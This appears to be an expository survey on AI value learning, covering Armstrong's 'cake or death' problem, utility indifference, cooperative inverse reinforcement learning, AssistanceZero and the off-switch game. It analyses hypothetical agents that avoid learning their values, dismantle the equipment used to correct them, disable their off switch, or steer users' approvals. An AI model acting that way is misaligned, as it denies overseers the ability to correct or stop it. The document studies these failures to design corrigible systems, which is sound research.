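Armstrong then found a case that this rule doesn't cover. The agent is again evenly split between cake and death. It knows it can make three of one but only one of the other, and it will learn which is which before it has to act. Without further guidance, it will make three of whichever is easier to make, for an expected value of 1.5.

Now suppose that a reliable person is about to tell the AI that the moral option is the hard one. After hearing this, the AI would make one of that option, worth 1, so it would prefer not to hear it. If it expected the person to say that the moral option was the easy one, it would expect 3 and be very eager to ask. If it considered the two answers equally likely, listening would have an expected value of 2, and it would have an ordinary reason to listen.

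The rule doesn't forbid the agent from avoiding the remark, because the remark doesn't favor either cake or death. After hearing it, the agent still gives each a 50% probability of being right and expects its later probabilities to average 50%. But the remark changes the link between values and facts. Before hearing it, the agent would have given cake a 50% chance of being right if cake turned out to be easy. Afterward, it would give cake no chance in that case.

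The rule therefore has to hold conditional on every fact *h*:

`E[P(C(u)) | h, a] = P(C(u) | h)`

Let *h* be "death is easy", and suppose the agent knows that it would hear the remark if it asked. Then the probability that death is right, given *h*, would be 0 after asking. The stronger rule makes that probability 0 without asking as well. The agent will make one unit of the hard option either way, so it gains nothing by not asking.

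An agent that satisfies both Dewey's formula and the stronger rule doesn't avoid free information about values, facts or combinations of the two. But it seeks information about its values only to make better choices, and would have no reason to seek it if it couldn't affect the world. Armstrong thought designers might want to make an agent seek this information for its own sake, at least while it is young. But then the agent could again have reason to avoid some conversations. For example, it might avoid someone it expected to contradict its earlier teachers, so as not to unlearn what it knew.

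He didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, and he suspected that requiring it for every fact might be too much. A year later, Everitt and Hutter used a related condition in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to keep an agent from wireheading, or taking control of its own reward signal. They pointed out that an agent that maximised its current mixture of candidate utility functions at each moment would try to avoid learning, so that its future selves would keep pursuing a similar mixture. Their agent instead weights the candidates by the probabilities it will assign them after seeing the reward, and it may take only actions that meet a consistency requirement. They proved that an agent restricted in this way avoids wireheading and can still learn the true utility function.

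### Would a proper Bayesian have this problem?

Some readers thought that Armstrong's problem was not real. One commenter on *Cake, or death!* argued that if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", it already has enough evidence to conclude that cake is right. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third kind of world, where nobody has said anything. The commenter then traced the disagreement to the word "world". Armstrong's worlds contained only what actually happens, while in standard decision theory a description of the world also includes what would happen under each action the agent might take. Under the standard definition, "the programmer would say cake" is true or false whether or not anyone asks, and the problem disappears.

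The argument came up again over the mixed case in 2014, when a reader objected that conservation of expected evidence already rules out any wish to stay ignorant. Armstrong answered with the example of a child who knows his mother would forbid him to take a cookie, but thinks taking it becomes wrong only when she says so. The child therefore takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong agreed that this was a stupid way to reason, but argued that nothing in the general idea of updating one's values prevents it, so designers have to build the conservation rule in.

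The readers are right about an agent that is trying to discover something already settled. If it has probabilities for what is right, what the programmer would say and how the two are connected, and if asking doesn't change what is right, then both of Armstrong's rules follow from the laws of probability. But Armstrong is right that a value learner need not be such an agent, because Dewey's formula accepts any rule for P(C(u) | w), including one under which a sentence has no weight until someone says it.

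The agent that avoids asking may be reasoning correctly. A commenter on Dewey's post noticed that the inner sum of the formula depends only on the world *w*, which makes it a single utility function written in a complicated way. When the agent foresees the answer, that function gives one point for a cake baked after the programmer has said "cake", and half a point for each death if nobody has asked. A flawless Bayesian with that utility function should avoid asking, so the mistake was its designers' choice of function.

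*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) supports the readers' side of the argument. It studies an agent that can refine its own values before it acts. London and Mohseni assume that the agent's current valuation of each option equals the average valuation it expects to have after reflection, and that it is unsure what it will conclude. Suppose it values sharing an orange at 5. On reflection it may find that one way of sharing is worth 7 and another 3, though it can't tell beforehand which is better. After reflecting, it can choose the better way instead of accepting the average. London and Mohseni proved that under these assumptions the expected gain from reflection is always positive. Like Armstrong, they assume the balance between present and future values and don't show how to build it into a machine. Their theorem also concerns an agent refining its own values,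 so it doesn't establish that a person's answers will satisfy the same assumptions.

### An agent that doesn't mind being changed

Armstrong's paper offers a second design, which he called more rough and ready. This agent has no probabilities for which values are correct. It follows one utility function, *u*, until its programmers send a signal telling it to follow another, *v*. To keep it from caring about the signal, they adjust its score at the moment of the switch. From then on it maximises

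`v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)`

together with a constant left over from earlier switches. The first adjustment takes away what the agent expects to achieve under its new goal, and the second gives it what it would have expected under the old one.

Suppose the agent bakes cakes and expects to earn 10 more points if it continues. Its programmers then signal it to switch to growing tomatoes, at which it expects to earn 4. The scoring rule subtracts the 4 points it expects from tomatoes and adds the 10 it expected from cakes, so its expected score after the switch is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, and it has no reason to block the signal. It also has no reason to talk the programmers into giving it an easier goal, because even one worth 40 points would leave its expected score at 40 − 40 + 10 = 10. The signal passes through a random device with a tiny chance of permanently blocking it, so that "no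 switch" is a real possibility. Armstrong proved that the agent acts as if its original goal, *u*, were its only goal before the switch, and as if its new goal, *v*, were its only goal afterwards.

Because the agent is indifferent to the change in its goal, it plans badly around it. If it can bake two cakes today or three next week, and it knows that its programmers will switch its goal from baking cakes to growing tomatoes tonight, it will still wait for next week and then never bake the three cakes. It would also destroy every tomato plant in the garden for a slightly better cake today. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and that indifference requires this.

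The design removes the agent's motive for avoiding the programmers' answers by making it indifferent to them, so it also gains nothing by asking what its next goal should be. Nor does it have any reason to maintain the arrangements for correcting it. It may take the signalling equipment apart if it needs the materials, or build other agents that don't have any. Armstrong noted that designers could add a preference for learning values here too, which would upset the balance by an amount they could calculate.

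The agent should accept only changes to its values that come through the proper procedure, and someone has to define that procedure. The formula also does not address whether the new values will be good, which Armstrong considered a much bigger part of the problem.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

An agent that has reason to ask must still notice when a case is in doubt. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) made it the first of eight research topics. The aim is a system that recognises when its training examples leave a case open, and questions the user only then.

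Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a US army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers then found that all the Soviet tanks in the training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The story may not be true, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues that his own laboratory had trained a program to identify insects on microscope slides, and that it had learned to go by the size of the air bubbles. A better tank classifier would have noticed that it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked about them.

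One existing method, called active learning, keeps a set of rules that fit the examples so far and asks about cases that would eliminate some of them. For example, it might ask about a picture of an American tank in sunshine, because the tank rule and the brightness rule classify it differently. A stricter version, called KWIK for "knows what it knows", classifies a picture only if every surviving rule gives the same answer, and otherwise reports that the picture is ambiguous. Suppose a KWIK learner starts with 100 rules, each of which gives a definite answer for every picture, and one of them is right. The answer to each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most 99 questions. It never misclassifies a picture, because the correct rule always survives.

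A KWIK learner doesn't weigh whether a question is worth the trouble, and a very improbable rule can force it to ask as easily as a likely one. That suits systems in which a single error could be disastrous. But in 2016 researchers had efficient KWIK methods only for simple sets of rules, and the guarantee fails if none of the rules is right. One variant tolerates that, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

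A Bayesian classifier could become unsure on its own about sunlit American tanks, but only if its designers had given it a variable for how much brightness matters. Neural networks tended to be overconfident. Many active learners assumed that future cases would resemble the training examples, which would stop being true if the Soviet army learned of the system and disguised its tanks.

An AI can also ask about pictures it is unsure how to classify without asking what the user meant. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to sort pictures by brightness and tries to find the exact boundary. It shows the user random pixels at medium brightness. The baffled user answers "not tanks" each time, and the classifier concludes that only very bright pictures count. Its questions are well chosen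 for locating the boundary of the wrong concept. A person would have noticed that the examples fit two concepts and asked which one the user had in mind.

A commenter on that page thought a fairly sophisticated system could predict what people would say about such cases, so the remaining problem was to make it want to ask. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what it means for one to "want" something, can't rely on already understanding those concepts.

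Noticing too many ambiguities is also a problem, because any set of examples leaves countless questions open. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that has learned about human welfare from examples and must find out which of their features matter. It might spend a week asking about differences in elevation and not ask whether people need brains until its programmers had lost interest.

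### What can go wrong when the AI checks with its user

Arbital's *Querying the AGI user* lists the difficulties that remain when an AI flags potentially bad plans and asks a person about them. The AI may fail to flag some really bad plans. Or it may flag so many that the user only has time to check the first 1,000, and one time in ten the really bad plan isn't among them.

The user may also be unable to judge what the AI asks about. The page gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, trying to explain to a person why a move might be bad. If the user can't understand the explanation, approval amounts to blind trust, and the designers might as well tell the AI never to do anything it has flagged.

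Checking with the user can go wrong even if the user is usually right. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad, and its user correctly rejects 95 of the bad ones and approves everything else. Five of the 905 approved plans are bad, so an AI that chose among them at random would pick a bad plan about once in 180 times. But if the bad plans score highest by the AI's own measure, an AI that searches for the highest-scoring approved plan will pick one of those five every time, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The page also raises the possibility that an AI learns to keep the user from seeing anything as potentially bad, or that its explanations change the user's judgement.

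Arbital's preferred setting for such questions was an AI that carries out limited tasks on human orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as an advantage that such a system can consult its user before and during a task, provided that it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that people could not keep up. If every medium-term decision needs a person, and that person needs help from other AIs that must consult people in turn, the human effort could grow exponentially. He suggested an AI that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the user would say. He argued that this AI should fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if a version that always asks would also have failed.

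The other side of the exchange held that predicting people well enough is much harder than following a limited order cautiously and asking about large side effects. An AI could make someone a burrito even if it couldn't predict what humanity would think of the long-term effects of machines making burritos.

An agent that obeys conservation of expected ethics acts on an answer as soon as it can foresee it, which pushes the agent towards Christiano's design. This stops it from gaining by not asking, but it also means that when its prediction is wrong, it may never ask the person who could have corrected it.

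## Assistance games from 2016: asking as part of the best joint plan

Dewey's formula lets a value learner use any evidence about what people want, but it doesn't model the people themselves. Someone who knows that a machine is trying to learn from her can choose what to show it, and the machine can take that into account. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model in which the person and the machine are both players, and the machine can ask a question as one of its moves.

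### Learning by watching

The model grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most points under a given reward function, a rule that gives points for what happens. IRL instead takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do. If a woman walks past one café every morning to reach another, she probably prefers the coffee at the second. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so some versions of IRL give each one a probability. Some also allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better actions more often, but not always.

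This suggested a plan for AI, which *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* outlines in what it calls a very naive sketch. Designers would take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to extract a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward function and then act on it. One is that the robot would adopt her wants as its own. If it watched her get coffee in the morning, it would want coffee for itself. This is easy to correct by giving the robot a fixed objective of getting her what she wants, which it can do better as it learns more about her.

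The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task well, as if no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. To learn well, the robot would also need to ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making coffee, even if the first few cups were bad, but in IRL it only watches.

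### Two players and one reward

An *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, is a cooperative game in which a human and a robot share one reward that only the human knows. It has eight components, shown here with their example of a robot that helps someone make office supplies:

| Component | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
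| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Her stock grows by whatever they make |
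| Θ | The possible values of θ, which describes what she wants | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and of θ | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | 1, so they count in full |

Before play begins, θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. Both players know P₀ and see every state and action. The robot's strategy can depend only on P₀, the states and the actions, so the robot can't use its score to infer θ.

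The definition doesn't mention questions, but if the designers let the robot speak, a question is one of its actions and the answer is one of the human's. The robot's reward is her actual reward, so if an answer would let it do something worth 7 more to her, the answer is worth 7 to the robot too. Her irritation at being asked lowers the same reward, so the robot asks whenever the answer is worth more to her than the bother, which is the calculation from the Tuesday meeting. Because she shares the reward, she also has a reason to answer truthfully, or to volunteer the information before the robot asks. A separate bonus for asking would distort this calculation, because the robot might then ask questions just to collect the bonus.

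Because θ is fixed before anyone acts and asking can't change it, the game also avoids Armstrong's "cake or death" problem. The robot and the human have the same goals by assumption, and building a machine for which that is true is a separate task.

### What the robot has to keep track of

Games in which partners hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks the first player has seen, and so on. In an assistance game, however, the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

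Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rulebook that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. Since the coordinator wrote the rulebook, it can use her action to update its probabilities for θ. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a problem in which one agent must act without seeing the whole situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of strategies in the game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same reward.

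The coordinator's best choice depends only on the state of the world and its current probabilities for θ, which are the same as the robot's. The robot therefore doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities. If a long conversation and a glance at her workbench would leave it with the same probabilities, the same plan is best after either.

The reduced problem is still hard because, with three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rulebooks to choose from at every step. The solution also describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on a rulebook before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow such a rulebook, though they thought the result might help train people as teachers.

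### Paperclips and staples

In the office supplies game, the human takes one turn, then the robot takes one, and the game ends. The robot learns nothing more after the human's turn, so it should act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible. Ninety staples are worth 90 × (1 − θ), 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, and 50 of each are always worth 50. The mixed batch is therefore best when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

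Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to ignore it will conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. The average of the values below 0.5 is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

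| She makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Giving up 0.02 on her own turn gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption on purpose, because teaching the robot gets them better results.

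Averaged over all the people the robot might meet, the gain is small. If every θ is equally likely, the pair earns 69 when she ignores the robot and about 69.27 when she teaches it. If the robot could ask her for the exact value of θ, they would earn about 69.28. Asking would therefore add about 0.28 to the pair's earnings if she doesn't teach, and less than 0.01 if she does. Whether the robot should ask depends on what it has already learned from her behaviour.

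Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot watched a path across a grid and had to infer which areas were valuable. An expert's path went straight to the best area and stayed there. A teaching path visited both good areas, and robots that saw such paths performed better afterwards across 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An algorithm played the human, so this doesn't show that people teach this way. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfectly so. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection it couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path.

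### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the 2016 paper, turned the model into general advice in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed three principles for designing AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

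In the game, these correspond to the shared reward, the robot's initial probabilities for θ, and the human's moves. Russell used "preferences" to mean everything people care about in how the future goes, and "behaviour" includes what they say when a machine asks them. He argued that such a machine would have reason to ask before doing anything drastic and to let people switch it off.

Yudkowsky's AI of 2001 also treated its goals as guesses about something outside itself. Russell is more definite about where the evidence comes from, but his third principle leaves open how to interpret it. A chess player who blunders didn't want to lose, so a machine learning from her moves needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions, including their mistakes. In a CIRL game this model is the human's strategy, and the accuracy of the robot's conclusions depends on how well it understands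 that strategy.

### Asking only when the answer matters

Many systems that learn from people separate learning from acting. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah described the general approach in an interview on the podcast TalkRL, designers ask people what the AI should do in particular situations, then train it to fit the answers as well as it can. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) compared two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In one, the system first learns a reward function and then acts on it. In the other, an assistant follows a single plan for both learning and acting. They showed that the two-stage design is equivalent to a restricted assistance game, in which the players only communicate at first and the robot acts afterwards.

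They illustrated the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is busy. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can only wait or guess, but an assistant can make the crust, which all three pies need, and ask about the filling when she is free.

An assistant can also avoid unnecessary questions by waiting until the answer matters. In another version, Alice wants an apple pie, but the apples may have worms, and the robot doesn't know whether she would want wormy apples in the bin or the compost. Suppose it finds worms one time in ten, each question lowers Alice's reward by 2, and choosing the wrong place lowers it by 10. Asking in advance loses 2 per pie. Never asking loses 0.5 on average, because the robot picks the wrong place in half of the cases with worms. Asking only after finding worms loses 0.2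 on average. A two-stage learner has to choose between the first two options, so it does best by never asking and guessing if it finds worms.

Waiting works only if the robot keeps its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the robot learns the true reward only later and can get no information about it before then. The best plan balances the reward the robot expects against its ability to pursue whatever goal the human turns out to have. For example, the pie robot can use flour freely, but it shouldn't throw out the only cherries.

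### Showing people what the robot has learned

In the best joint plan, the human's choices also depend on what the robot believes, because she needs to know what it still has to learn. In the game, she can work out its beliefs because she knows its starting probabilities and sees everything it sees. A real person can't work out a robot's beliefs this way, but the robot's questions give her some clues.

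Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has learned that its owner wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them, so it shows her two movements and lets her choose. If it picks the movements only to gain information, one may stay low and stack the dishes while the other stays high and doesn't stack them. Her answer settles the height, but the question makes her think the robot is still confused about stacking. If it picks them only to show what it knows, it may stack the dishes both times and vary the height within each movement, so that both have the same average height. She can then see what it is unsure about, but it learns nothing from her answer.

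Habibian and colleagues scored each question on how much the robot expected to learn from the answer and how well the question would show the person what the robot already knew. In simulations, people learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only for what the robot would learn than from random ones. They learned much more from questions chosen on both criteria, and the robot learned just as quickly.

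They then let ten people decide when a robot had learned enough to work alone, with a limit of twelve questions. The robot had usually learned the task after two to four questions. People who got the combined questions typically stopped after about six, while those who got purely informative ones answered all twelve. The study was small, but it suggests that a slightly less efficient question can spare the robot's owner several others, a benefit that the simple value of information leaves out. A full assistance game would already count this benefit, because unnecessary questions lower the shared reward. Habibian and colleagues added it by hand, as a separate term in the score.

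### AssistanceZero and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game in the style of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct step either one takes and lose a point for each wrong step.

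PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Its early guesses about blocks were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. But they warned that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself, an incentive that the shared reward removes.

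AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero is given the rules and scoring, but an assistant has to work without being told what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. For every position in the grid, the network gives a probability for each type of block, and AssistanceZero averages over these probabilities when it scores a simulated move. In a game this large, these predictions serve as the robot's belief about θ.

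The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Models designed only to maximise reward built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only copied people's moves made small errors that accumulated, and built too slowly. The best approach combined copying with planning.

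With that model as the player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert's help, built 3%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both assistants with 16 people. The participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

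This assistant can't ask questions in words, because it can only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This works in a game where anyone can undo a mistake in seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the same method to chatbots, with messages as the moves and a language model playing a user with a hidden task. They expected this to reward clarifying questions, but they didn't test it.

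### Settling the goal in one move

Even in a small assistance game, a robot can go badly wrong if it misreads its partner. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. The two possible shapes are A, which needs both new blocks at the side, and B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

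Suppose the human wants A, but the robot starts out 80% confident that she wants B. She puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its confidence in A rises from 20% to only 33%, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have become certain of B and completed it with a block at the side. She gets the wrong shape either way whenever the robot's initial confidence in A is below one third.

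Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human chooses her move with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wants B does slightly better by putting her block on top, because an ordinary robot can then identify her goal with certainty, but might get it wrong if she put the block at the side. The robot therefore infers that a block at the side means A, and puts its own block there too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint plan if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't leave the human worse off. The computing time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, because signalling there leaves the human 0.02 worse off.

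They call their robot *corrigible*. The word usually describes a system that lets the people responsible for it correct it, modify it or shut it down. They use it more narrowly, to mean that a person can steer the robot to any goal through her actions, whatever the robot believed at first.

The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations with two shapes. If people don't choose their moves as signals, the method can do worse than ordinary IRL. Suppose 80% of people want B, and they put their block at the side half the time without thinking about the robot. The ordinary robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The new robot builds A whenever it sees a block at the side, so it is right only 60% of the time, though it is always right with people who signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers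 have raised this worry, and answer that their robot at least responds to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That is a good answer if people can learn the convention, which a study with real users could test.

### Harder cases

All these games assume that the human knows what she wants and that her preferences don't change. One of the ten people who taught Habibian and colleagues' robot changed their preferences several times, so it was unclear when the robot had finished learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people already know their preferences. Its robot helps someone who chooses repeatedly among options while still finding out which she likes. If the robot asks her early, she may give a sincere answer that she later takes back.

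The robot must also know how the human behaves, and a wrong model of her can make it confident of the wrong goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies players who meet repeatedly and improve with practice. It measures the gap between the pair's reward and the reward the best joint strategy would have achieved, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for this setting.

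Conversation remains difficult for exact methods because people can want and say almost anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that existing programs for solving assistance games can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Their own system looks only a limited number of steps ahead when it compares asking a question with taking an action, and doesn't try to compute the best joint plan.

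## The off-switch game: leaving the decision to a person

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he and his Berkeley colleagues published three years before his book. A machine with fixed goals has a reason to resist being switched off because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Yudkowsky's AI with three fixed supergoals had a similar reason to resist correction. The paper uses a small assistance game to work out when a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone.

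### Act, switch off or defer

The robot moves first and is considering one action. It can take that action immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it would like to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. This last option is *deference*, which means leaving a decision to a human when the agent could have acted on its own.

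Let U be the value of the action to the person. It can be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. She knows U, but she can't write down everything she wants, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. As in any assistance game, the robot's payoff is the same as hers.

Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. The main result then takes four steps:

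1. If the robot acts, the result is U, so acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities.
2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
3. If it defers, the result is U when U is positive, because she allows the action, and 0 when U is negative, because she blocks it. Either way the result is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0), so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].
4. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0. The same must be true of the averages.

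Therefore

`E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)`

and deferring is at least as good as the better of the other two options. Its advantage over acting is the chance that the action is bad times the average harm if it is. Its advantage over switching off is the chance that the action is good times the average benefit. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, both advantages are positive and deferring is strictly best. If it is certain about U, deferring only ties with the better alternative.

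For example, suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting, entirely because the person prevents the harm. If the probability that the action is good is 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so deferring is still better, but only by 0.1.

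This is Good's theorem about free information, with the human's choice as the answer. The robot learns from her choice whether U is above or below zero, and the gain of 4 is the value of that information. She doesn't have to explain how good or bad the action is. The arithmetic is the same as in the Tuesday meeting example, although there the assistant acted on the answer and here she can act on it herself by pressing the switch.

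This works only if her choice depends on U. If she flipped a coin over whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its action was a good idea. They contrast their game with a 2015 study by Nate Soares and others, in which the human's decision to press the switch was effectively random in this sense. The best that study could achieve was a robot that had no preference about being switched off, much like Armstrong's indifferent agent. A robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

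### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. If the human in the example errs with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| Her error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
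| 20% | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

Acting and deferring tie when her error rate e is 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. These two rates match at the tie whenever the possible gain and loss are equal. With stakes of 10 and a probability p that the action is good, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (p − e). A robot that favours acting should therefore defer when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when she would make fewer mistakes than it would.

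The rule changes when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 4.5, while deferring to a person who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.5 − 14.5e. The robot should therefore defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, even though it has only a 5% chance of being wrong itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human whose mistakes are mostly about things that matter little. She allows the action with probability

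`1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))`

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 nearly half the time, an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, and an action worth 50 less than 1% of the time. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under these assumptions, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

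`σ² × S − |μ| × C`

Here C is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as U rises. The part after the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. The part before it is the expected gain from her being more likely to allow better actions, and it counts for more when the robot is less certain about U.

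Their example of a robot that shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car is almost certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Bell curves and this particular pattern of mistakes make the mathematics easier but are often unrealistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and how often the human chooses correctly in each case.

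Different kinds of bad supervisor lower the value of deferring by different amounts. With the original stakes of 10 and −10, deferring to a supervisor who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by consulting her. Deferring is worth 4 if she allows every good action but misses half of the bad ones, and 3 if she catches every bad action but blocks half of the good ones. The overcautious supervisor does worse than the lax one here only because good actions are more common than bad ones.

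Wängberg and colleagues model a person's mistakes by supposing that she sometimes becomes a rational player with the opposite goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes aren't trying to harm themselves. That is true of people, but it doesn't affect the result, because she has only two options and the wrong one is also the worst one, which a player with the opposite goals would choose.

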